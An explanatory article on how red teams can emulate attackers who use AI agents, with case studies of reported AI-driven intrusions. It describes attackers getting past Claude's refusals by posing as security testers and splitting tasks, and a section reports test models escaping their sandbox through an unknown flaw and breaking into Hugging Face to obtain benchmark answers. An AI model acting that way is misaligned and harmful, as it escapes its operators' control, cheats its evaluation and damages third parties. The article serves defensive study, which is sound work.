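# Emulating AI-enabled attackers in red-team exercises

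## Penetration testing, red teaming and threat emulation

Threat emulation, also called adversary emulation, tests an organisation's computer defences by having an authorised team imitate the known behaviour of a particular attacker or type of attacker. This team is called the red team, and the defenders who try to detect and stop it are the blue team. Red teams developed the method with human intruders in mind. Since late 2025, some intruders have handed whole stages of an attack to AI agents, which are language models that operate software tools and choose their own next step. A red team that wants to imitate current attackers therefore has to decide how to account for these agents.

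Emulation is one of several kinds of security test, and practitioners use the names loosely. An imaginary accounting firm helps show the differences. It has forty employees, a web page where clients upload documents, a file server full of tax records, a payroll system, and two IT staff who look at security alerts when they have time.

### What each kind of test is for

The IT staff can run a vulnerability scan in an afternoon. A program checks each machine for known flaws and reports missing patches and risky settings. The firm learns which known weaknesses it has, but not whether anyone could use them to reach the tax records.

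An accounting firm might hire penetration testers to try to break into its systems. The *penetration testing* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary gives seven definitions, the fullest of which describes evaluators who mimic real attacks and look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would. At the accounting firm, a flaw in the upload page and a reused administrator password might together open the file server. The testers give the firm a list of vulnerabilities to fix. However, they often examine one system in isolation. According to the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's handbook for testing financial firms, such tests leave out the full course of a targeted attack on an organisation's people, processes and technology.

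A red-team exercise covers the whole company. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes the target as the organisation's mission or business processes. According to *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), such a campaign often starts outside the network with an attempt to deceive an employee, and the testers try to avoid detection because the defenders do not know an attack is under way. The owners of the accounting firm would commission one to learn whether somebody could redirect a payroll payment, and whether the two IT staff would notice in time. If they do not want to pay for weeks of fake emails and phone calls, they can order an assumed-breach test, in which the testers start with a foothold inside the network, as if an employee had already opened a malicious attachment.

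Threat emulation adds a specific opponent. The firm asks whether it would detect and stop, for example, the gang that has been robbing accountants this tax season, and the red team uses only that gang's methods, even when it sees an easier way in. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines emulation as applying what analysts know about particular adversaries, and red teaming as applying an adversarial mindset without that intelligence. Not everyone uses the terms this way. The ECB's "intelligence-led red team test" is emulation in Strom's sense, and most practitioners call the attacking team a red team in either case.

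Some of this work can run unattended. Industry analysts call the products that automate it breach and attack simulation, and *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* (2025) sorts them into two groups. Automated penetration testing looks for every possible attack on an environment. Automated emulation checks whether the steps of one documented attack method would go undetected or succeed there. The accounting firm might run automated emulation every night to check that an alert that worked last month still works.

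The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) defines purple teaming as a collaborative test that involves both the testers and the blue team, so the test is no longer secret from the blue team. The IT staff review the attack with the testers to work out why the staff missed a step and what would have caught it.

Threat-led penetration testing combines several of these, but despite its name it is closest to emulation. Specialists gather intelligence on the attackers a firm is likely to face, and testers turn it into scenarios and carry them out on live systems. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test. Under the ECB's framework, the active attack lasts at least twelve weeks and is followed by a step-by-step replay with the blue team and a purple-team exercise. Tests usually take place every three years, and firms do not pass or fail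 them. European Union law requires these tests of systemically important banks, central securities depositories and other large financial firms, and regulators also set rules for the scenarios. The accounting firm would never be covered, though its bank might be.

### The stages of an intrusion

The Commission's regulation and the ECB's framework divide an attack into the same six stages. During reconnaissance the attackers collect information, for instance from the accounting firm's website and its employees' social media. Weaponisation means preparing for this particular target, perhaps by inventing a plausible new client. Delivery is the launch of the attack, when the "client" sends an email with an attachment. Exploitation is the break-in, when an employee opens the attachment and the attackers gain control of a laptop. During lateral movement they go from that laptop to other machines,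 reusing access they pick up on the way. Finally, they carry out the actions on target, such as copying the tax records.

In real intrusions, attackers skip stages, return to earlier ones and change their aims as they go, which is why the most widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour does not put its categories in sequence.

### Tactics, techniques and procedures

That catalogue is ATT&CK, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes and updates twice a year. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains its three basic terms with a single example. A tactic is the reason for an action, in this case to obtain passwords. A technique is the method used, here extracting the credentials that a computer has stored. A procedure is the specific implementation, down to the tool that a named group used and the part of the system it read. ATT&CK also has a level between technique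 and procedure, the sub-technique, which describes the method more narrowly without tying it to anyone's use of it.

These levels matter to a defender. Strom and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants to see a computer's network settings. A blue team that watches for one standard command will catch that procedure but miss an attacker who uses the same technique and gets the settings another way.

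ATT&CK came out of emulation exercises. From 2010, MITRE ran a heavily monitored section of its own corporate network where one team played known attackers and another hunted for them, and the two teams needed a common vocabulary. The first version dates from September 2013, and the public release in May 2015 had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The version of 13 October 2026 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Its additions include AI-enabled techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

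Each technique has its own page, with a description, the systems it applies to, ways to detect and counter it, and examples of attackers who have used it. Other pages list the techniques used by a particular group, and red teams build their exercises from these. Most entries come from public incident reports, so unreported behaviour is largely absent.

Strom and colleagues also warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist. Attackers run that network-settings command, so it belongs in ATT&CK, but office staff also run it whenever a connection fails. An alert on every use would overwhelm the accounting firm's two IT staff. A record they can consult later may be enough.

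### Emulation plans

A red team uses an emulation plan to turn catalogue entries into an exercise. ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's programme for testing security products, publishes the plans from its past rounds, which have three parts. The intelligence summary describes whom the attacker targets, how and, where possible, why, with references to public reports. The operational flow outlines the scenario from the break-in to the attacker's goal. The step-by-step plan sets out each action, in one version for people and another that a program can execute.

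For the accounting firm, the summary might describe a gang that steals tax records and demands money for their return. The flow would run from the fake client's email to an employee's laptop, then to the file server and out of the network. The detailed steps would specify what the testers do at each point.

The order of the steps is often the least certain part of an emulation plan based on public reports. According to MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans*, many of these reports analyse malware or the initial break-in, but few describe how attackers combine techniques or what they do at the keyboard. For its plan imitating APT3, a hacking group, MITRE filled the gap with its staff's general experience of red teaming. It also let operators vary the implementation as long as they still behaved like APT3.

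### Why a fixed plan is a limited imitation

A fixed attack plan is useful for measuring defences. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says that an exercise yields data rather than an anecdote if the red team writes the plan first and executes it identically each time. *COHORT* (2026), a system that replays attacks on a network before and after its defenders harden it, leaves out attackers who re-plan, so that any change in the outcome comes from the new defence.

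A test that follows a fixed plan is a worse imitation of an intruder than one that adapts. For example, the plan may have the testers take the office manager's password from a laptop and use it on the file server. If the office manager has not logged in to that laptop, the password will not be there. A real attacker would look at what else was on the laptop and carry on from that.

In *Automated Adversary Emulation* (2018), Miller, Alford and colleagues at MITRE argued formally against a line of research in which a program computes the whole attack in advance and then follows the script. Such a program can handle some uncertainty, such as whether an exploit will work on a machine, by preparing a branch for each case. Stolen credentials are harder to plan for. An attacker who extracts them from a computer may get none, some for unfamiliar accounts, some that are useless for now, or some that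 work at once, and often gets a mixture. Nobody can list the possible results beforehand, because they include accounts the attacker has never heard of. Miller and colleagues call this unbounded uncertainty.

In their notation, a fully informed planner has the problem π = ⟨P, A, I, G⟩, where P is the set of all propositions about the network, A is the set of actions, each with its preconditions and effects, I is the starting state, and G is the goal. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from I to G. The attacker at time i has a different problem, πᵢ = ⟨Fᵢ, A, I, G⟩, where Fᵢ ⊆ P contains only the propositions that the attacker knows to exist. The attacker may not know whether those propositions are true. For example, an attacker who finds an account named joe can wonder whether joe is an administrator without yet knowing. A plan cannot branch on a proposition outside Fᵢ, and the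 attacker enlarges Fᵢ only by acting. The attacker therefore picks the best action now, observes the result, and then picks again.

MITRE's CALDERA system worked on this principle. At every turn it updated its record of the network, found the actions whose preconditions held, built candidate plans up to a fixed length and scored them. It then executed only the first action of the best plan, observed the result and planned afresh. A plan of n actions had the score

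S = R(a₁)/1 + R(a₂)/2 + … + R(aₙ)/n,

where R is the reward attached to an action, so a valuable action counted for more the sooner it came. Earlier versions had followed a hard-coded scheme of states and transitions. With the new planner CALDERA took over entire laboratory networks, although Miller and colleagues had run no rigorous trials and reported that the search grew out of hand as plans lengthened and networks became more complex.

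MITRE still maintains the system, now under the name Caldera. Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2025), in *Bounty Hunter*, count more than 1,700 attack actions in it and describe two remaining limits. Caldera covers only what happens after the break-in, and repeated runs generally produce the same sequence, so a blue team that has done the exercise once knows what to expect. Re-planning alone therefore does not make an attacker unpredictable. Their planner, an add-on to Caldera, chooses actions at random, favouring those with high rewards, and its users can make the imitated attacker stealthier or noisier. They also want users to be able to repeat a run exactly, for instance by fixing the random seed, so that researchers can compare defences. Even with a fixed seed, however, a run takes a different path once a new defence blocks a step.

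In *Autonomous Threat Emulation and Detection Using Agentic AI*, Yin (2026) criticises static tests that "quickly become obsolete". This seems too harsh, because an accounting firm still needs a fixed test to check whether last month's repair works. It also needs an opponent who re-plans, in case the repair has only led the attacker to find another way in.

### AI agents and scaffolds

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It acts, reads the result and chooses its next action in a loop. CALDERA already ran such a loop in 2018, but its planner could combine only actions whose preconditions and effects its programmers had written down. A language model reads the result as text and can propose a step that nobody encoded. At the accounting firm, an agent might find a memo on the file server, infer from it that payroll closes on Thursday, and rearrange its work accordingly.

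It might also misread the memo. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues report that attack tools based on language models invent facts, rely on outdated information about vulnerabilities and tend to use certain methods, such as brute-force guessing, among other faults. However, the tools they reviewed ran on models that are now several generations old.

A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, passes the model's commands to other programs and returns their output, stores what the agent has found so far, and in larger systems divides the work among several agents. A description of an AI-enabled attacker therefore has to cover the scaffold as well as the model.

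### Two meanings of "AI red teaming"

The phrase "AI red teaming" has two meanings. It can mean attacking an organisation with the help of AI, or in imitation of an attacker who has that help. It can also mean testing an AI system itself, by trying to make a model give harmful answers, leak data or misuse its tools. If the accounting firm put a chatbot on its website, testers might plant instructions in an uploaded document to see whether the chatbot follows them, an attack known as prompt injection.

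Emulating AI-enabled attackers tests a firm's network and the people who defend it against an attacker who uses AI. MITRE (2026) describes work on AI as the target in its Secure AI project, whose initial scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The project team plans to connect these scenarios to Caldera, so the platform will be used for both kinds of test, and customers will not be able to tell from its name which kind a supplier is offering. A single exercise can also include both, as when an attacker's agent tries to manipulate the firm's chatbot while breaking into the network.

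## What makes an attacker agentic

"AI-enabled" can describe a gang that uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in its emails, or one whose software works through a company's network overnight, unsupervised. These attackers call for different exercises because they differ in how much of the intrusion they have handed over to a machine. Three questions help to establish how much an attacker has handed over.

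### Three questions

The most important question is who chooses the next step. Suppose intruders on a laptop at the accounting firm find the office manager's password. They could try it on the file server or the payroll system, or leave it unused to avoid setting off an alert. If a person makes that choice, the AI is a tool, no matter how many of the commands it runs.

It also matters whether the model or the intruder carries out the step. A model can recommend the file server and leave the intruder to log in, or it can log in itself.

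The remaining question is how long the system runs between human decisions. It helps to count actions as well as hours, because an agent can do more in an hour than a person can, and to note which stages of the intrusion the system went through unattended. An approval counts as a decision only if the person might have refused, so someone who approves every request within two seconds is supervising very little.

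An attacker is agentic if they let an AI agent choose and carry out successive steps of an intrusion. Using software that runs unattended is not enough. A computer worm, for example, can copy itself from machine to machine for years without a human decision, but its author fixed its steps in advance.

### Four ways of using AI

| Use of AI | Who chooses the next step | Who carries it out | Time between human decisions |
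|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A person | A person, or ordinary software that the person starts | One step |
| Malware that queries a model | The malware's author, in advance, with the model filling in details | The malware | No fixed limit |
| Agent directed step by step | A person | The agent | One task, often minutes |
| Agent that links stages | The agent | The agent | Hours or days |

Preparation includes looking up the accounting firm's staff, drafting the fake client's email and writing the malware in the attachment. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers becoming more productive at this work. The blue team may notice better emails, but it still faces a human intruder.

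Some malware queries a model while running and acts on the answer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported such programs in active operations in November 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) names PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL among them. "Self-evolving" suggests more independence than this design requires. A program that changes its own behaviour may be harder to recognise, but its author may still have decided when it would consult the model and what for.

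An intruder directing an agent step by step might tell it to search a laptop for passwords, read the result, and then tell it to try one on a file server. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a similar operation in June 2025 and called it "vibe hacking". The attackers used AI during the intrusions but still directed the work themselves.

An agent that links stages starts from a goal, such as stealing the firm's tax records. It searches the laptop, tries the password, looks for another way in when that fails, and eventually copies the files. Its operator may still approve some steps. One intrusion can also combine several of these uses, so a description of an attacker should include what the AI did at each stage.

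### Autonomy, skill, speed and scale

Reports on AI-enabled attacks tend to conflate autonomy with other qualities that make an attacker dangerous, such as skill. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analyses records of what attackers typed to their AI tools, which researchers at the security group Cisco Talos collected from the attackers' computers. Novices could produce malicious software that worked, but it did little and they could not improve it. Experienced attackers got sophisticated results from the same kind of tools. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that agent frameworks lower the skill an attacker needs. Both findings can be true, since a framework may help a beginner do more than before and help an expert even more. Neither finding shows how much autonomy an attacker gives the agent, since a beginner may leave every choice to it because he has no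 idea what to do next.

Speed does not make an attacker agentic either. An ordinary network scanner sends requests faster than anyone can type, but it makes no choices. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that after vendors patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of which did not work. Google also counted 22 zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. Those numbers suggest that attackers are finding flaws faster, but they do not show whether a person or an agent decided to use them.

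Autonomy can increase an attack's scale, because one operator can leave several agents working at once, but so can a simple script with a long list of targets.

### Approval between stages: GTG-1002

The best-documented case of an agent that links attack stages under human approval is an espionage campaign Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to GTG-1002, the company's label for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

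People chose the targets. They also had to get past Claude's training against harmful requests, and did so by posing as employees of legitimate security firms testing defences. Their framework split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless on its own, and gave these tasks to several instances of Claude.

Claude then did most of the hands-on work. It mapped networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, worked out which stolen credentials opened which systems, and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. It kept records as it went so that the attackers could resume a campaign after a break or pass it to another operator. The attackers mostly used open-source penetration-testing programs, and their own engineering went into connecting these programs to the model.

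The operators stepped in when the campaign was about to escalate. They approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to reach other machines, and the final choice of data to take. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. If the longer runs took more human time, Claude worked for roughly 18 to 30 minutes per minute of human time.

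Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the volume, speed and pattern of requests to its own model, which peaked at several operations per second. It also notes that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, as one would expect if it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

This is good evidence that nobody typed each request. It is weaker evidence about who chose the next step, because Anthropic says the software around Claude kept track of the attack and managed the transitions between phases, so ordinary programming may have determined some of the steps. Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude, so its records omit whatever the operators planned, read or did with other tools. Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure its share of the decisions, because the few minutes in which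 somebody decided whether to break into a government agency mattered more than most of the hours of work around them.

Claude also made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### One operator, many agents

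By autumn 2026, attackers no longer had to build their own framework. ARTEX, an open-source framework built for penetration testing and red teaming, coordinates several agents. Its author withdrew it on 8 October, but YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that modified copies and a paid edition remained in use. It also reports that one copy contained a backdoor, so intruders may have gained access to some of its users' systems. On 30 October, Google and its incident-response unit Mandiant published guidance for defenders. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes highly automated intrusions at "machine speed" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks.

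The security company CrowdStrike had described one such campaign the day before. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that a group with links to China, which CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The campaign began on 17 October, nine days after ARTEX's author withdrew the tool, and ran for 11 days. The agents shared what they learned, changed course when something blocked them, and avoided machines that ran endpoint detection software, which watches a computer for signs of intrusion. In one intrusion they read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, for planning alone. A victim's network would not normally hold a record of token use, so CrowdStrike presumably had access to records from the attackers' side.

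Trent stresses that a human operator ran the whole campaign, mostly by directing the agents rather than typing commands. The agents chose many of the steps within an intrusion. The group attacked 200 organisations but may not have broken into all of them.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated attacks with the same division of labour. Its report, *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), concerns Cairn, another open-source agent framework, and describes the breaches as autonomous. But EconoTimes' account of the investigation, *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), says that human operators ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Unit 42 found unauthorised access or data retrieval at ten of them. Its researchers could not match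 every operation to a target, which suggests that much of their evidence came from the attackers' systems, because anyone investigating a victim's network would know who the victim was.

Both descriptions can be true if the agents worked on their own within an operation and people chose which operations to start. A red team that read only the title would leave those people out of its exercise.

### Handing over after the break-in

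In a separate set of campaigns, attackers brought in the agent only once they had access. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) presents Unit 42's findings on attackers who used autonomous agents and standard tools to work across several platforms. According to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026), Unit 42 tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026, with targets in government, logistics, hospitality, manufacturing, agriculture and education. In every case the attackers first exploited a vulnerable web application to plant a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder run commands on a server remotely, and then handed the attack over to an agent.

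In one attack, the agent started from the first server, did reconnaissance, and then mapped the victim's cloud systems, website and databases. It was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands, an average of one new command every ten or eleven seconds. Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands while a person was in control. The comparison is rough because an average and a median are different measures, but it suggests the agent was only about twice as fast.

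Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. That averages only about one command every two minutes, so the agent must have been idle for much of the time or waiting for something, possibly a person.

The evidence consists of these timings and the scripts, which contained section headings and notes on the agent's reasoning. People carried out the break-in, and an agent that linked stages of the attack did the work inside the network. A red team could reproduce this arrangement with an assumed-breach test.

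### AI in the workshop

In other cases, it is clearer that AI helped build the attack than that it controlled the intrusion. CyberInsider reports that Google attributes a credential-theft operation from the second quarter of 2026 to a financially motivated attacker who used several agents to build and launch it in less than six hours. The attacker compromised an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of prepared instructions for agents. SecurityBrief Asia also reports that the attackers planned, built and ran the campaign after gaining access. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* credits the agents with the initial break-in too, but this is probably a misreading, since the other two accounts agree.

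Google based its findings on Mandiant's investigations at victim organizations, its own tracking of attackers, and activity it detected on its platforms. This evidence makes the speed credible, although the six hours exclude any time the attacker had already spent preparing the instructions. It does not establish how often a person intervened, because the attack could have finished within six hours whether someone checked the agents' work every ten minutes or left them unattended for a while.

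UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking cybercrime group, is a more instructive case because investigators saw its files. Baccio's *Is cyber missing the marque* summarises findings that Cisco Talos first reported in August 2026. After breaking into web servers, the group used agentic AI to write operational playbooks, automate exploits, troubleshoot and develop its own malware, including software meant to blind security products. CyberInsider adds that Talos found AI-based testing tools and AI-written documentation on the group's infrastructure. Talos concluded that the group was using the material in real operations because one guide contained details from an actual intrusion.

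In December, Talos published an analysis of 6,360 files from a server that the group had left exposed. Chen (2026), in *Countering AI with AI*, found target lists and scanning activity covering 656,857 systems, of which 20,427 were of high interest to the group. The logs showed much more scanning than success. ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* (2026) reports that the group managed to run commands on 24 of 13,028 machines with one kind of web-hosting software, or about one in 540. The successful break-ins relied on old flaws for which patches already existed. A more ambitious attempt, to recover an encryption key, failed.

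Baccio wrote in August that agentic AI let attackers scale complex operations "with ruthless efficiency". The group's files support the claim about scale but cast doubt on the efficiency, and they leave it uncertain how autonomously the AI acted. Chen identified 209 files, about three percent of the total, with strong signs that AI had helped to create them. The rest were mixed or inconclusive. When a model writes a script and a person runs it later, the model has helped to prepare the attack but has not carried it out. There is strong evidence that the group used AI to build its tools and to troubleshoot during intrusions, but weaker evidence that an agent took an intrusion from one stage to the next without help.

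### Nobody in the loop

The clearest case of an agent choosing its own way through a real intrusion involved no human attacker. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intrusion into its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents carried out the entire intrusion. The agents entered through a malicious dataset, collected credentials, and moved into several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company reconstructed these events from a log of more than 17,000 actions.

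At that point Hugging Face assumed it was dealing with an attacker and did not know which model was involved. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced the models were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking benchmark, with their usual refusals reduced and their network access restricted. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that enforced the restriction and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

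OpenAI's staff set the goal and the conditions, but they did not choose Hugging Face as a target or approve any of the steps. The account is unusually reliable because it has two independent sources, the victim's log and the operator's own investigation. It shows that an agent can carry an intrusion through several stages against a company's live defences. However, it is not evidence of what criminals or spies do, since nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in. Hugging Face's first interpretation also shows how little a victim can learn about intentions from even a very detailed log.

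Google says it has found what it believes is the first attack to run from start to finish without human involvement. Otto describes a system that the company's analysts call "exploit_agent", which they attribute to Russian speakers because of comments in the code. Its agents compare widely used software before and after each security patch, work out what flaw the patch repaired, write an exploit and launch it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

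People still built the system and supplied its access to commercial models, and a configuration file showed users where to enter their keys. That is compatible with Google's claim, which concerns the intrusion itself. A more serious question is how much the agents chose. Comparing the code, inferring the flaw, writing the exploit and launching it form a fixed sequence, at least in outline, and the system's developers may have set it in advance. If so, Exploit_agent would run longer without a human decision than GTG-1002's framework did, but would make fewer choices of its own about where to go next.

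### The dispute over autonomy

Investigators disagree about how much control attackers have handed over to AI, though some of the disagreement is about words. Anthropic presented GTG-1002 as the first documented attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". A year later, Google presented exploit_agent as the first with no human in the loop. Both claims can be true, because "largely" allows for some human involvement in GTG-1002. They are harder to reconcile with Biasini's statement in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, that the capabilities existed and "the only missing ingredient is malicious intent". GTG-1002 involved malicious intent, so the statement makes sense only if Biasini meant an agent that runs without approval between stages.

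Unit 42 has published both views. Its November reports describe autonomous agents in real intrusions, but in a Unit 42 interview, a speaker named Richard calls fully autonomous attacks an emerging capability and expects attackers to use AI mainly to improve the existing stages of an attack. If "fully" means that no person chooses the target or runs the campaign, most of the cases above support him, because people did at least one of these in every malicious case except, perhaps, exploit_agent.

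The evidence itself is also open to doubt. The companies that publish these findings sell AI models or security products, and alarming attackers are good for their business. Anthropic's report names no victims and gives no network addresses, file fingerprints or other technical indicators that would let outsiders look for the same activity, so readers have to take the figure of 80 to 90 percent on trust. In Anthropic's favour, it disclosed that only a handful of intrusions succeeded and that Claude invented results, and neither detail makes the story more impressive. The Hugging Face incident later made the general claim much more plausible, though it cannot confirm the percentage.

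It is easy to read too much into signs that a model wrote a script. The headings and reasoning notes that Unit 42 found may show where the text came from, but a person could have pasted it in. Chen considers AI authorship and the attackers' intentions among the judgements most at risk of unsupported inference, and had people review such conclusions closely. Timing is useful evidence, but quick, regular commands can also come from an ordinary script. A stronger sign of an agentic attacker is a command that makes sense only in light of the previous result, especially if no script's author could have expected that result.

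Claims of success need a separate check because an agent's own records may include break-ins that never happened. Talos separated confirmed events from the claims of scanning tools before giving any material to a model, and its researchers then compared the model's conclusions with the original files. In this case, the more careful analysis made the attackers look less capable, which partly answers the suspicion that vendors exaggerate.

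The attackers' prompt logs are the most direct evidence of whether the operator or the agent chose the steps of an attack. They can show whether the operator told the agent to try one password on one server or only asked for the tax records, and how long the agent then worked before the operator's next message. If that message gives no more direction than the title of Biasini's article, "Keep going, bro. You've got this!", the agent is choosing the steps.

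## What a catalogue of attack techniques captures and misses

Red teams usually plan an exercise from a list of ATT&CK techniques. The catalogue classifies attackers' actions but not who chose them, so an intruder who picks every step and one who leaves the choices to an AI agent can end up with the same list.

### The argument from technique coverage

The usual argument for planning an exercise from a catalogue like ATT&CK is that it lists the techniques attackers use, and that these techniques characterise an attacker, at least in the respects that matter to a defence. If so, an exercise that covers the right entries is realistic.

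The first premise has served defenders well. The accounting firm gains more from knowing that a gang reuses stored passwords, a habit that is harder to give up, than from knowing which address the gang's emails came from last month, which the gang can change in minutes. The second premise is roughly true. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", so new behaviour does enter the catalogue, though late.

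Even if both premises hold, the conclusion depends on what "covers" means. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) uses "implementation" to mean a behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique, such as scheduling a program on a Windows computer with a script rather than a standard command. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's alerts can detect two, Feffer scores the coverage as 2/8. Many companies colour a technique green on a chart as soon as they have any alert for it, so two companies with very different defences can show the same green box. Red teams have a similar problem, because testers who carry out a technique in one way have tested only one implementation, while an agent that rewrites its tools after a failure may try several others the same afternoon.

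A list also leaves out the order of events. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, MITRE's research partnership with industry, observed in *Attack Flow v3* (2022) that defenders usually track one action at a time, while attackers combine several in sequence. This was more than three years before anyone reported an agentic attacker.

Better lists could fix many of these problems, but agentic attackers raise a harder one. They call into question the premise that an attacker's techniques describe it well enough to plan a test. One intruder might check with a person before every step, while another uses the same techniques but lets an agent work through the weekend. A list of techniques would not show this difference, which the test plan needs to reflect.

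### A year of banned accounts

The largest body of evidence on this is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators found the accounts. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match against ATT&CK, so the 832 are not a random sample of the accounts the company banned.

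For each account, they summarized what its user had done, extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures from the summary, and matched these to the version of ATT&CK then current. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
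| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help building and hiding their tools. Only 54 used Claude to move between machines (lateral movement), which made up 0.7 percent of all observations. An exercise modelled on the typical account would therefore test the blue team against a human intruder with better malware.

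The mix of techniques changed slightly over the year. Between the first six months and the second, attempts to list the accounts on a network rose by 8.9 percent and automated theft of data by 6.2 percent, while capability development fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent. The techniques that became more common are ones an attacker needs after breaking in. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in each half.

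### The risk score

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score. It has three parts:

R = T + V + I, where T ≤ 35, V ≤ 35 and I ≤ 30.

T, for threat, reflects how clear the person's malicious intent was, how skilled they seemed, whether other intelligence pointed to them and how they tried to avoid detection. Claude graded their skill from their prompts and tool use. V, for vulnerability, reflects how much the model could contribute to the harm and how the person accessed the model. Agentic coding tools and direct programmatic access earn the most points here because they can automate actions. I, for impact, reflects the actual or potential consequences.

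Security analysts traditionally multiply scores for threat, vulnerability and impact. This suits the question of whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks any one of them fails. But Anthropic wanted to know which accounts most needed attention, and Guru and colleagues give two cases in which a product would mislead. In the first, a beginner playing with a coding agent accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. The product is zero because the beginner has no malicious intent, even though the exploit is dangerous. Adding the scores instead would give 50 if, say, vulnerability scored 30 and impact 20. In the second case, a criminal uses Claude to write working malware, but there is no sign yet that anyone has deployed it. The product is again zero, although this is when Anthropic would most like to step in.

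Because the score adds its components, it measures how concerning a case of misuse is and no longer predicts success. An unlucky beginner and a determined criminal with poor tools can receive the same total.

The share of accounts scored at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (r = 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one) and explained only about 7 percent of the variation in risk. Skill was correlated only slightly more strongly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28).

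These figures show that counting techniques does not work, but the kind of technique mattered a good deal. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique was as strong a marker of risk. To that extent the study supports the first premise, because a red team would learn something important about an attacker from knowing that they used AI for lateral movement.

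### GTG-1002's ordinary list

GTG-1002, the espionage group whose framework let Claude do most of the hands-on work, is the main case against judging an attacker's risk by the number of techniques it uses. Its risk score was 100, which requires full marks on all three parts that are added to make the score. Yet Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That is nearly twice the median of 16 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

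The researchers attribute the difference to how the group connected the techniques. The group's scaffold let the agent use what it found at one stage to begin the next, and the agent adjusted when it met systems nobody had told it to expect, such as one that certified packaged software before release.

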